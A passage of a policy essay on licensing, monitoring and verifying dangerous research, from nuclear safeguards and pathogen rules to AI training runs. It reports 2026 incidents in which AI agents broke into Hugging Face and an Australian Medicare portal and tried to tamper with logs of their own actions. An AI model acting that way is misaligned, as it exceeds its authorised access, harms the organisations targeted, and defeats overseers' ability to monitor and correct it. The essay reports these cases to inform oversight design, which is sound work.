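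National authorities can also review one another. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their nuclear power plants, normally every three years, and answer questions from other countries' officials. In a similar system for dangerous research, each authority could explain a few of its past approvals to the others. This would help a well-meaning authority that lacked experience. But the reviewers could not order changes, and they might be too polite to embarrass one another.

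Only conditional market access directly changes what the host stands to gain. If other countries refused to buy products from a state with inadequate rules, and the host lost 9 as a result in the earlier example, approving the experiment would leave it with 8 − 9 = −1. The chemical treaty has a limited version of this, which bars members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the treaty. This rewards joining but does not penalise members that never pass the required laws. Some proposals for AI go further and would have each country's rules certified. Trade restrictions work best against a small exporter. A country with a large market of its own could ignore them, and might also have the most dangerous laboratories.

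### Which technologies suit which arrangement

National approval suits research that many laboratories do, where the danger depends on details such as staff and equipment, and where an accident would mostly harm the country that approved the work. Gram-scale work on nerve agents fits this description well. No international committee could usefully review every antidote test, and a leak would mainly threaten the laboratory's own staff and neighbours.

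International review becomes more attractive when harm from an accident could spread worldwide, only a few laboratories need to do the work, and the work has so little commercial value that the host loses little if permission is refused. Live smallpox virus meets all three conditions. Most pathogen research does not, because thousands of laboratories do it. An international body could still review a few experiments, such as recreating an extinct virus, while states handled the rest.

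International operation depends on a material or a plant that is hard to replace and hard to hide, as uranium mines and enrichment plants seemed to be in 1946. It also requires the leading states to give up work they may consider vital to their security, so it is much easier to set up before anyone has a lead, which was no longer possible for the atomic bomb by 1946.

The controls that governments choose for a technology can also become inadequate as it develops. Lilienthal's consultants asked how an authority could take back an activity from states if new discoveries showed that it was dangerous, but they left the answer to later negotiators. By the time of such a discovery, a state might have spent years building laboratories and an industry around its licences. A treaty that leaves approval to states should therefore specify from the start what evidence would place a type of experiment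 under stricter control, and who would decide.

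## Speed of harm: whether approval and monitoring can act in time

An authority that can inspect a laboratory and revoke its permit may still act too late. Monitoring can prevent a disaster only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to irreversible harm

where both sides count from the start of the dangerous activity or accident. Suppose a laboratory begins forbidden work that will do irreversible damage after ten days. Inspectors notice after two days, officials take three more to decide, and the police need one to close the building. The response takes six days and works. If the damage became irreversible after four days, the same officials would be two days late.

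Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, since officials may still make the wrong decision. When a project cannot meet it, monitoring alone will not prevent the harm. Officials then have to reject the most dangerous projects before they start, and containment has to keep an accident from reaching anyone, or at least slow it down.

Detection is often the slowest step. If inspectors come once a month, violations that began on random days would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, but someone who breaks the rules deliberately can start the day after a visit and have almost a month before the next one.

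### Slow, local and spreading harm

Some harm builds up slowly. If a government secretly diverted the whole output of a medical facility making 10 kg of nerve agent a year, it would need ten years to accumulate 100 kg. Inspectors visiting once a year would have several chances to notice the diversion.

A leak of the same agent can kill people in the laboratory within minutes, before any outside official could respond. But the amount in the building limits the damage, so the authority can protect the neighbours in advance by capping that amount. It can protect the staff by checking the ventilation and the supply of antidotes before it issues a licence.

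A contagious virus is harder to control because one infected technician can start an outbreak, and people who have never been near the laboratory can then spread it. A computer program that copies itself to other machines poses the same problem, and so does a dangerous method once somebody has published it.

If the number of infected people doubles every 3 days, one case becomes 2^(*t*/3) cases after *t* days. A 21-day delay allows seven doublings, which multiplies the number of cases by 2⁷ = 128, so ten cases become 1,280.

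The same formula gives the time officials have to contain an outbreak. If health workers can trace and isolate at most 100 cases, an outbreak that starts with one person exceeds their capacity after about 20 days. Twice the staff could handle 200 cases, but that would add only three days. Detecting the outbreak a week earlier would help as much as having five times the staff.

(Real outbreaks do not double at a steady rate for long. People become immune or change their behaviour, and a single case often infects nobody. The formula is a guide to the early weeks of an outbreak that has already taken hold.)

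The algae in an ocean fertilisation experiment also multiply, but they soon run short of nutrients. In LOHAFEX, the German and Indian experiment of 2009, an order to stop within the first 18 days would have prevented the second dose, which was half the iron. An order after 21 days would have come too late to prevent either dose, but the total would still have been only 4 tonnes of iron.

### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on the condition

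The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and research to bombs. Its inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must detect the loss.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of which is the isotope uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

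For the second question, the glossary estimates a *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary also sets a target for detecting an abrupt diversion of each kind of material:

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
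| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The target time for detecting diversion is longer for irradiated fuel because the fuel is intensely radioactive and a state would have to separate the plutonium from it chemically. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

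Monthly inspections are too infrequent to detect the diversion of uranium metal in time. A state that took 25 kg of uranium-235 in metal form the day after an inspection could have finished bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the IAEA's principle that the time taken to detect a diversion should roughly match the time needed to convert the material into bomb parts. Even if the two matched exactly, governments would have no time left to decide what to do and stop the programme.

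A state would probably need longer than the conversion time, which excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. The estimate also assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else. Inspections are partly meant to deter, so even late detection has some value if it makes a government expect to be caught. Baker (2023) makes a similar point about AI in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, arguing that states are much more likely to break an agreement if others cannot catch them quickly and reliably.

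The goals of one month, three months and one year no longer apply uniformly. In 2001 the IAEA could already allow longer intervals in a country where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. It began writing plans for individual countries in the early 2000s and has extended them since. For each country, its staff work out the plausible routes to a bomb and set targets, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. Those targets determine how often inspections take place.

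The monthly standard still matters for the most sensitive material. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reports that IAEA guidelines call for a monthly check on highly enriched uranium. Iran stopped inspectors from checking its stock after American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, and five months later the IAEA called verification "long overdue".

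On 13 November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not establish where Iran's enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The missing material includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had missed about 17 monthly checks, while converting unirradiated material into weapon components is estimated to take at most a few weeks. This does not show that Iran diverted anything, and the strikes may have destroyed equipment needed to convert the material that quickly. But no inspection schedule can ensure that diversion is detected in time if a state can keep inspectors out.

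### Two AI incidents in 2026

An AI *agent* is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching websites or running code. In at least two well-documented cases in 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The targets were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

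| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity | Mainly 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identifies it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI reports it | 21 July, publicly | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| Delay from activity to report | 8 days from the end of the peak | About 12 weeks |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack.

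*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (Tom's Hardware), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion, two days after detecting it. The target therefore acted in time, but the developer did not. When OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, it said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be true, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

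In the Medicare case, an agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline drawn from government emails and text messages. The agent accessed the files early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past agent activity. The company took another 29 days to email the Australian agency that runs the portal. The agency took the portal offline five days later, 88 days after the agent accessed the files.

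The slow response apparently did not prolong the intrusion, since OpenAI found no evidence of continuing access. It also found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But if the agent had done something irreversible on 19 June, nobody could have prevented it.

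Both cases show that an agent can finish what it is doing before its developer notices, but they don't prove that detection has to take this long. According to Forlini, the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack began in May, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. There may have been weeks to act after those signals appeared.

Two incidents are also too few to establish how long such responses usually take. The two delays measure different things, since 20 July is when OpenAI traced the attack and 10 September is when it told the Australian government. The known incidents are also only those that somebody found. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents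 by Australian inquiry*. The government had not noticed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

The dates also do not prove that prior approval would have prevented either incident. OpenAI described its test environment as highly isolated, and an official reading that description might well have approved the test. To check the description, a reviewer would have had to test the isolation or hire someone to do it. The Medicare incident would have been even harder to prevent this way, because a request to research medical spending would probably have looked harmless.

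### Approving work in stages and stopping it automatically

*Staged permission* lets a team do a small part of a project and then requires it to wait while officials examine the results. Because the work stops at the end of each stage, officials can take a month to decide without letting the danger grow. If the LOHAFEX team had needed a second permit for its second dose, the authority would have had 18 days of measurements to review before deciding.

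A similar rule for AI could divide a training run into stages. A developer with permission for 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have to pause after each 10²⁴ FLOP, test the model and get approval to continue, perhaps by updating its safety case. The pause must also cover use of the model, or employees could use a dangerous version while officials were reviewing the test results.

Staged permission works if danger grows gradually and tests reveal it, but not if a single stage could cause a catastrophe. The first infected ferret in a flu experiment may already carry a virus that could start a pandemic, so an authority should approve the first stage only if containment is good enough for the worst plausible result.

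A *stop condition* is a result or event, chosen before the work begins, that requires the team to halt. It cuts decision time almost to zero because nobody has to debate what to do when it occurs. The American pathogen policy of 2026, for example, requires approved work to stop at once if it turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research. In Baker's example for AI, developers would have to stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective benchmark.

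The American condition still relies on a scientist to recognise the result and admit it. Software can enforce some conditions automatically, such as by shutting down a test when a model contacts a machine outside its permitted environment. Such a rule could have ended the Hugging Face intrusion much sooner, provided the models could not interfere with the monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, found that agents had tried to tamper with logs of their actions. The system that checks the condition therefore needs records that the model cannot alter.

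A team that keeps losing work to false alarms will want a looser threshold. But if false alarms stopped a project for one day a month, they would slow it by only about 3%. That delay seems worth accepting when the alternative is a response that takes a week or more.

### Emergency orders and reporting deadlines

No list of stop conditions can anticipate everything, so an authority also needs the power to suspend work at once and hear the company's objections afterwards. To prevent abuse, the law could make each suspension expire after a week or two unless a court or an independent panel renews it.

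Split governance makes it harder to stop harm quickly when the danger crosses a border. Australia could take its portal offline, but it had no authority over OpenAI's computers in the United States. A treaty could require the national authority where the developer works to suspend an activity when another state presents credible evidence of harm. Without that duty, the affected state can only request a suspension. The developer can also act by itself. OpenAI deactivated the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, but only after tracing the activity to its own agents.

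A reporting deadline limits how long a developer can keep an incident to itself. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. In September the company said it would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had run from 12 August in the Medicare case, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI sent its email.

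Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. If a deadline starts at discovery, a company can benefit from not looking, so the deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

Someone also has to read the report promptly. OpenAI emailed its report of the breach to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. An AI agreement could require each state to name a contact point, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and to staff it at night and at weekends.

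### When defenders have to wait too

Prior approval also delays research that could protect people. Even an emergency review under the American pathogen policy may take 30 days. If an outbreak doubled every 3 days without slowing, it would grow by a factor of 1,024 in that time. Developing a treatment would take longer than that anyway, but starting a month later could still lead to many deaths.

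Hugging Face faced a version of this problem during the July attack. Its security team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team switched to a model it could download and run itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". The filters were company restrictions, not a licensing rule, but a slow licensing office could obstruct defenders in the same way.

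An authority can approve particular teams and procedures for defensive work before an emergency. For example, a hospital laboratory could hold a standing permit to test existing drugs against a new virus and report each use afterwards. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, though only after the attack. Exempting everyone who claims to be doing defensive work would be a mistake, because the early steps of defence and attack can look identical.

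The objection is weaker for research that creates a new threat in order to study it. If a two-year project to make a flu virus more contagious had to wait the 90 days allowed for an ordinary review, its results would arrive about 12% later. That delay is modest given the chance to find a fault in the containment before the virus exists.

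## Concealed research: what verification can and cannot find

Staged permission, stop conditions and emergency orders only work if an authority knows what a project really involves. Concealment can take four forms:

| What happens | Who is in the dark | Does national approval help? |
|---|---|---|
| A state runs a secret programme | Other states | No, because the authority belongs to the state that is hiding the work |
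| A private group works without telling its government | The government and other states | Yes, if officials can search premises, trace purchases and prosecute |
| An applicant gets permission for one project and does another | The authority | Yes, if it checks the work as well as the paperwork |
| A government knows that a project breaks the rules and does nothing | Often other states | No, because the authority already knows or has orders not to look |

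When a government hides research or tolerates it, other states need evidence that does not depend on its word.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded the weapons work it had just renounced. Much of this work went on at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. The cover was plausible because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

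In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. A formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The best evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, and he banned the programme by decree. Russia also acknowledged past offensive research in a declaration to the United Nations that year, but American and British officials considered it incomplete. The three governments agreed in September 1992 to allow visits to one another's sites, yet Russia's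 main military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

A licensing office in Moscow would have made no difference, since the government that ran the programme would have run the office too.

### The iron release off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation put about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the Pacific, west of the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, without a permit. This was about five times as much as the LOHAFEX team used. The company wanted to feed salmon and sell carbon credits, and residents of Old Massett, a Haida village, had voted to finance the project.

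How much the Canadian government knew is disputed. Environment Canada, the federal environment department, said that it had warned the company in May that it would need a permit, and that it had never approved the release. The company's president said several federal departments had known about the plan. Both accounts could be true. NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, had lent the project 20 instrument buoys. It complained that the company had not told it about plans to discharge anything.

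The release became widely known in October, when the *Guardian* reported it. Canadian investigators searched the company's offices the following March, eight months after the iron went into the water, and no prosecution appears to have followed. The parties to the London treaties expressed grave concern in late 2012 and adopted their amendment on ocean fertilisation a year later.

The company avoided its own government's permit system and, according to NOAA, misdescribed the project to a foreign agency. Canada may also have ignored the plan, depending on how much officials knew after May. Either way, more international inspections would probably not have helped. If the department's account is right, Canada did not stop the ship even though it had a law against the release and advance notice of the plan.

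### Declared sites and challenge inspections

In routine inspections under the chemical treaty, inspectors visit only the sites that governments declare, so they will not find a laboratory that a government has left off its list.

A *challenge inspection* is meant to fill this gap. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any State Party can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another. The accused state must allow the inspection and give access to establish the relevant facts, though it may protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but it has only 12 hours to do so and needs a three-quarters majority.

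*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no state has ever used its right under the treaty to demand an inspection. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but did not request one. Governments rarely explain such decisions, but there are several likely reasons. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared, even if the accuser named the wrong building. The accused may also respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's laboratories.

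The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection would have tested the allies' evidence, although Syria might have obstructed the inspectors. Wasil and colleagues describe how Syria failed to comply with OPCW inspections and later lost some of its rights under the treaty.

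The Arms Control Association (2021), an American research and advocacy group, urged states to set a precedent for challenge inspections. That seems sensible, because a first request in a less serious case would make later requests look less like accusations of war crimes. As long as no state requests these inspections, a state with a hidden laboratory has little reason to fear them.

### Declaring research that uses no nuclear material

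Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. Baker found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Governments responded by strengthening the system, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their inspection agreements.

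Under the protocol, a state must declare the location of any nuclear fuel cycle research and development that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. For example, it must declare a state laboratory that tests an empty uranium-enrichment centrifuge. For private work on enrichment and some other sensitive processes, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to supply the same information.

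The definition leaves out theoretical and basic scientific research. A physicist with a new theory of how to separate isotopes would probably not have to appear in a declaration until somebody began developing a machine to do it. The drafters may have thought theory was too widespread to monitor and too far from a bomb to justify the effort.

The protocol also makes it easier for inspectors to visit places outside the usual list, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker reports that inspections of suspected undeclared sites are much more frequent under the protocol, and that the strengthened system has had no known major failures. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a programme that went undetected.

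A state can also decline to adopt the protocol. Iran had not adopted it in 2002, when an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed its secret nuclear work. After this disclosure, IAEA inspections confirmed that Iran had breached its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Defectors and dissidents matter because they can point inspectors to undeclared sites. Intelligence agencies can too, and the IAEA relies on their voluntary tips to help identify suspect sites. But an agency may withhold a tip to protect a source, and a state that receives one may suspect the sender's motives.

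A treaty can make it safer for insiders to speak. Scher suggests anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He points to an American programme for reporting financial offences, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international body would need to fund rewards another way, since a state that runs a secret weapons programme is unlikely to pay a fine.

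A large programme can stay secret for many years. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and went on for some 17 years after the treaty before Pasechnik defected. Fear of the same secret police kept its staff quiet, and many knew only their own part of the work, so their decisions about whether to report it were far from independent. By contrast, if 200 people who knew about a project each independently had a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

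### The odds of discovery

Inspections follow the same arithmetic. If each one has a chance *p* of finding a violation, and the chances are independent, then the chance of finding it in *n* inspections is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each monthly inspection has a 10% chance of finding a violation (*p* = 10%), twelve inspections will find it 72% of the time. If the project finishes after three inspections, the chance falls to 27%. Each of those three would need a 34% chance of success to match twelve at 10%. Frequent but weak inspections therefore suit stockpiles that take years to build but are a poor defence against a short experiment.

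A series of clean inspection reports is weaker evidence of compliance than it may seem. Suppose other states initially think there is a 10% chance that a government is cheating, and each inspection independently has a 10% chance of detecting cheating if it is happening. Their estimate should fall only to about 7.5% after three inspections that find nothing, and to about 3% after twelve.

The formula fails when every inspection has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the forbidden work is at a site inspectors never visit. If it is at a site they do visit, each inspection has a 20% chance of finding it. The first inspection still has a 10% chance overall, but twelve inspections now succeed only 47% of the time:

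0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹²) ≈ 0.47

More inspections cannot raise the figure above 50%. One good source who knows about the other site would help more than further visits to the same buildings. This is the main reason to combine inspections with whistleblowers and intelligence, which usually fail for different reasons.

### The tests that the 1963 treaty left out

When states cannot verify compliance with a ban, they may agree on a narrower one. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so somebody would sometimes have to inspect the site. As Daley describes, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

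The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but permitted them underground. The United States and the Soviet Union could each monitor the ban without sending anyone onto the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries continued to develop weapons through underground tests for decades.

Daley argues that both three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical answers. Opponents of a ban could always demand more certainty by imagining a more elaborate way to cheat. Better instruments still helped, and an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the monitoring system for the comprehensive ban.

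### Large AI training runs are easier to find than algorithm research

Similarly, states can monitor large AI training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. They mostly cannot monitor the development of new algorithms, meaning better procedures for training or running a model, because an algorithm may begin as a few pages of code.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that outsiders can mostly find data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. They caution that the figure rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Intelligence agencies may do better.

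Sales records provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably have identifiable owners too. New chips should be easier to follow because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. But inspectors who know who owns a chip would still have to find out where it is and what it is being used for.

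Finding a data centre may also take longer than the forbidden training run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could take about 17 days to complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run described at the start. Monthly inspections could miss it, much as they can miss the conversion of uranium metal. Daley makes the related point that if a model is copied before anyone detects the run, other states would have information but no warning. A rule on training would therefore need continuous records from known data centres.

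Algorithm research leaves much less to find. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the technical advances behind two AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developers made about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Inspectors could still detect concealed research when somebody tries to apply it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually need more chips to find out which ideas are useful. If they use a monitored data centre, inspectors could check whether the training run uses a suspicious new method. There are also few researchers to track, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide by Scher's estimate, and many work for well-known companies. Tracking them will help less if AI systems take over most of the research, because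 a model has no career or colleagues to investigate.

Scher studied how to verify a draft agreement to restrict some AI research from his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is uncertain how easy verification would be. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best for covert projects, and prefers automated review of code and model use for declared companies. The distinction between AI training and algorithm research resembles the one in the Additional Protocol, which covers development work but not theory, but the step from theory to a working system can be much shorter in AI.

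### What inspectors could use now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could already verify a project in which they pool AI resources, because a shared institution gives its members plenty of information. States could not yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Even then, compliance with detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify.

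Checking a data centre is difficult because the owner wants to keep its models and data secret. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do it in three steps:

1. Equipment at the data centre computes a short code from each file it processes. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.
2. If inspectors want to check a training run, the owner takes the original files to a neutral data centre that both sides have examined.
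3. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes, run agreed tests and release only the results.

The owner can show that a run stayed within a FLOP limit without handing over the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version of this check that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. An inspector can later ask the owner to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The method does not address computing at undeclared sites.

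In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely separate approaches to verification, three that rely on technology and three on people. They think the approaches that rely on people are closest to ready, while the technical ones need development and testing against determined opponents.

| Method | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Now, according to Baker and colleagues | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
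| Recording equipment outside the chips | First devices perhaps within months, according to Harack and colleagues; wide use would take longer | Covers only data centres that inspectors know about |
| New security features inside chips | Several years, according to Harack and colleagues | States may not trust the manufacturer |
| A neutral data centre for tests | Construction could start now, according to Harack and colleagues | No publicly known way to secure it fully against the most capable attackers |

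AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states need not wait for this equipment, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies. With access to messages, code and records of computer use, the inspectors could question staff and look for forbidden training runs, much as Soviet and American inspectors once counted each other's warheads.

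This seems to contradict the Oxford study because the two start from different assumptions. Harack and colleagues looked for methods that would work even if states insisted on protecting military and commercial secrets. AI Frontiers assumes that frightened governments would give up many of those secrets, and adds that rival spies can already steal much of what AI companies know. Inspectors could probably enforce many rules inside the companies they visited, but a government that believed its lead in AI was decisive would have little reason to let them in. Inspectors would also still have to rely on chip records and intelligence to find projects elsewhere.

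### The price in secrets and privacy

Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. To check a FLOP limit, inspectors may ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and when they are busy. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal where a country's computing is weakest and which sites are used for military work. A government that fears this will restrict access, which makes its rivals more doubtful and gives them a reason to demand more. AI tools could speed up this cycle because they can find both violations and military secrets in the same data.

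Daley recommends that inspected states be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Some information would still leak, so the parties would have to decide in advance how much they could tolerate. Harack and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases, human assessors who examine secret material might have to live and work in isolation for years, but they expect this to be unworkable in most situations.

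Verification would also burden researchers. Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes monitoring software on work computers, searches, undercover operations and lie detectors. He warns that officials could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Lie detectors seem especially hard to justify, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening employees.

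Independent judges could approve searches, and automated checks could pass only suspicious results to a person. Neither safeguard would help much in a country where the government controls the judges and wants to silence a scientist. A confidential channel for whistleblowers is much less intrusive, needs no new technology, and is one of the few measures that could reveal secret algorithm research. Governments could therefore reasonably set one up before agreeing on anything else.

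## Which AI experiments would need approval, and what the law covers now

An inspector at a data centre needs to know which experiments there required approval. Drug regulators usually approve a specific molecule, which stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, as Carpenter and Ezell explain in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). An AI developer, by contrast, changes its model throughout training, connects it to other software and may run hundreds of copies together. An authority could decide which experiments need approval based on the size of the training run, the model's capabilities, the kind of work or the size of the developer.

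### The size of the training run

Legislators have mostly used training computation to decide which AI models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold in California's law is 10²⁶. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a training run of that size, so it knows the approximate total before it starts and could state it in an application.

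A compute threshold covers the largest general models, whose abilities are hard to predict. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows that models above 10²⁶ FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The number was a rough way to identify the next generation of models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at programming, although its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

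The law also has to specify which operations count. Suppose a run planned at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP crashes near the end and engineers restart it from the halfway point. By the time it finishes, the computers have done about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but only 8 × 10²⁴ of them shaped the final model. The run crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ only if the discarded operations count. The law must also specify whether to include the computation that another model used to write the training data. A developer close to the limit will prefer the method that gives the lower figure.

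### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years achieves what would have taken

*C* × *g*ᵗ

at the start. With a threefold improvement each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after two years does what once needed 9 × 10²⁵. With a sixfold improvement the factor is 36, so the same run does what once needed 3.6 × 10²⁶.

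To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in the first case and 2.8 × 10²³ in the second. If they left the threshold unchanged, the run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP described at the start would not need approval, even when it could match the ability of an older run five times the original threshold.

The computation needed to reach a given AI capability is falling, but nobody knows the rate well enough to write it into a statute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Over two years, that is a reduction by a factor of 8, with a range of about 3 to 28. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and longer thinking time, which have contributed much of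 the progress since, so the computation needed for a given level of useful ability may be falling faster.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies train models above it, including models that are no longer close to the most capable. Officials then spend their time on ordinary products while a smaller, more efficient model goes unexamined. An authority could revise the threshold every year, but it would need good evidence about capability to do so, and with that evidence it might prefer to regulate by capability directly.

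### What the model can do

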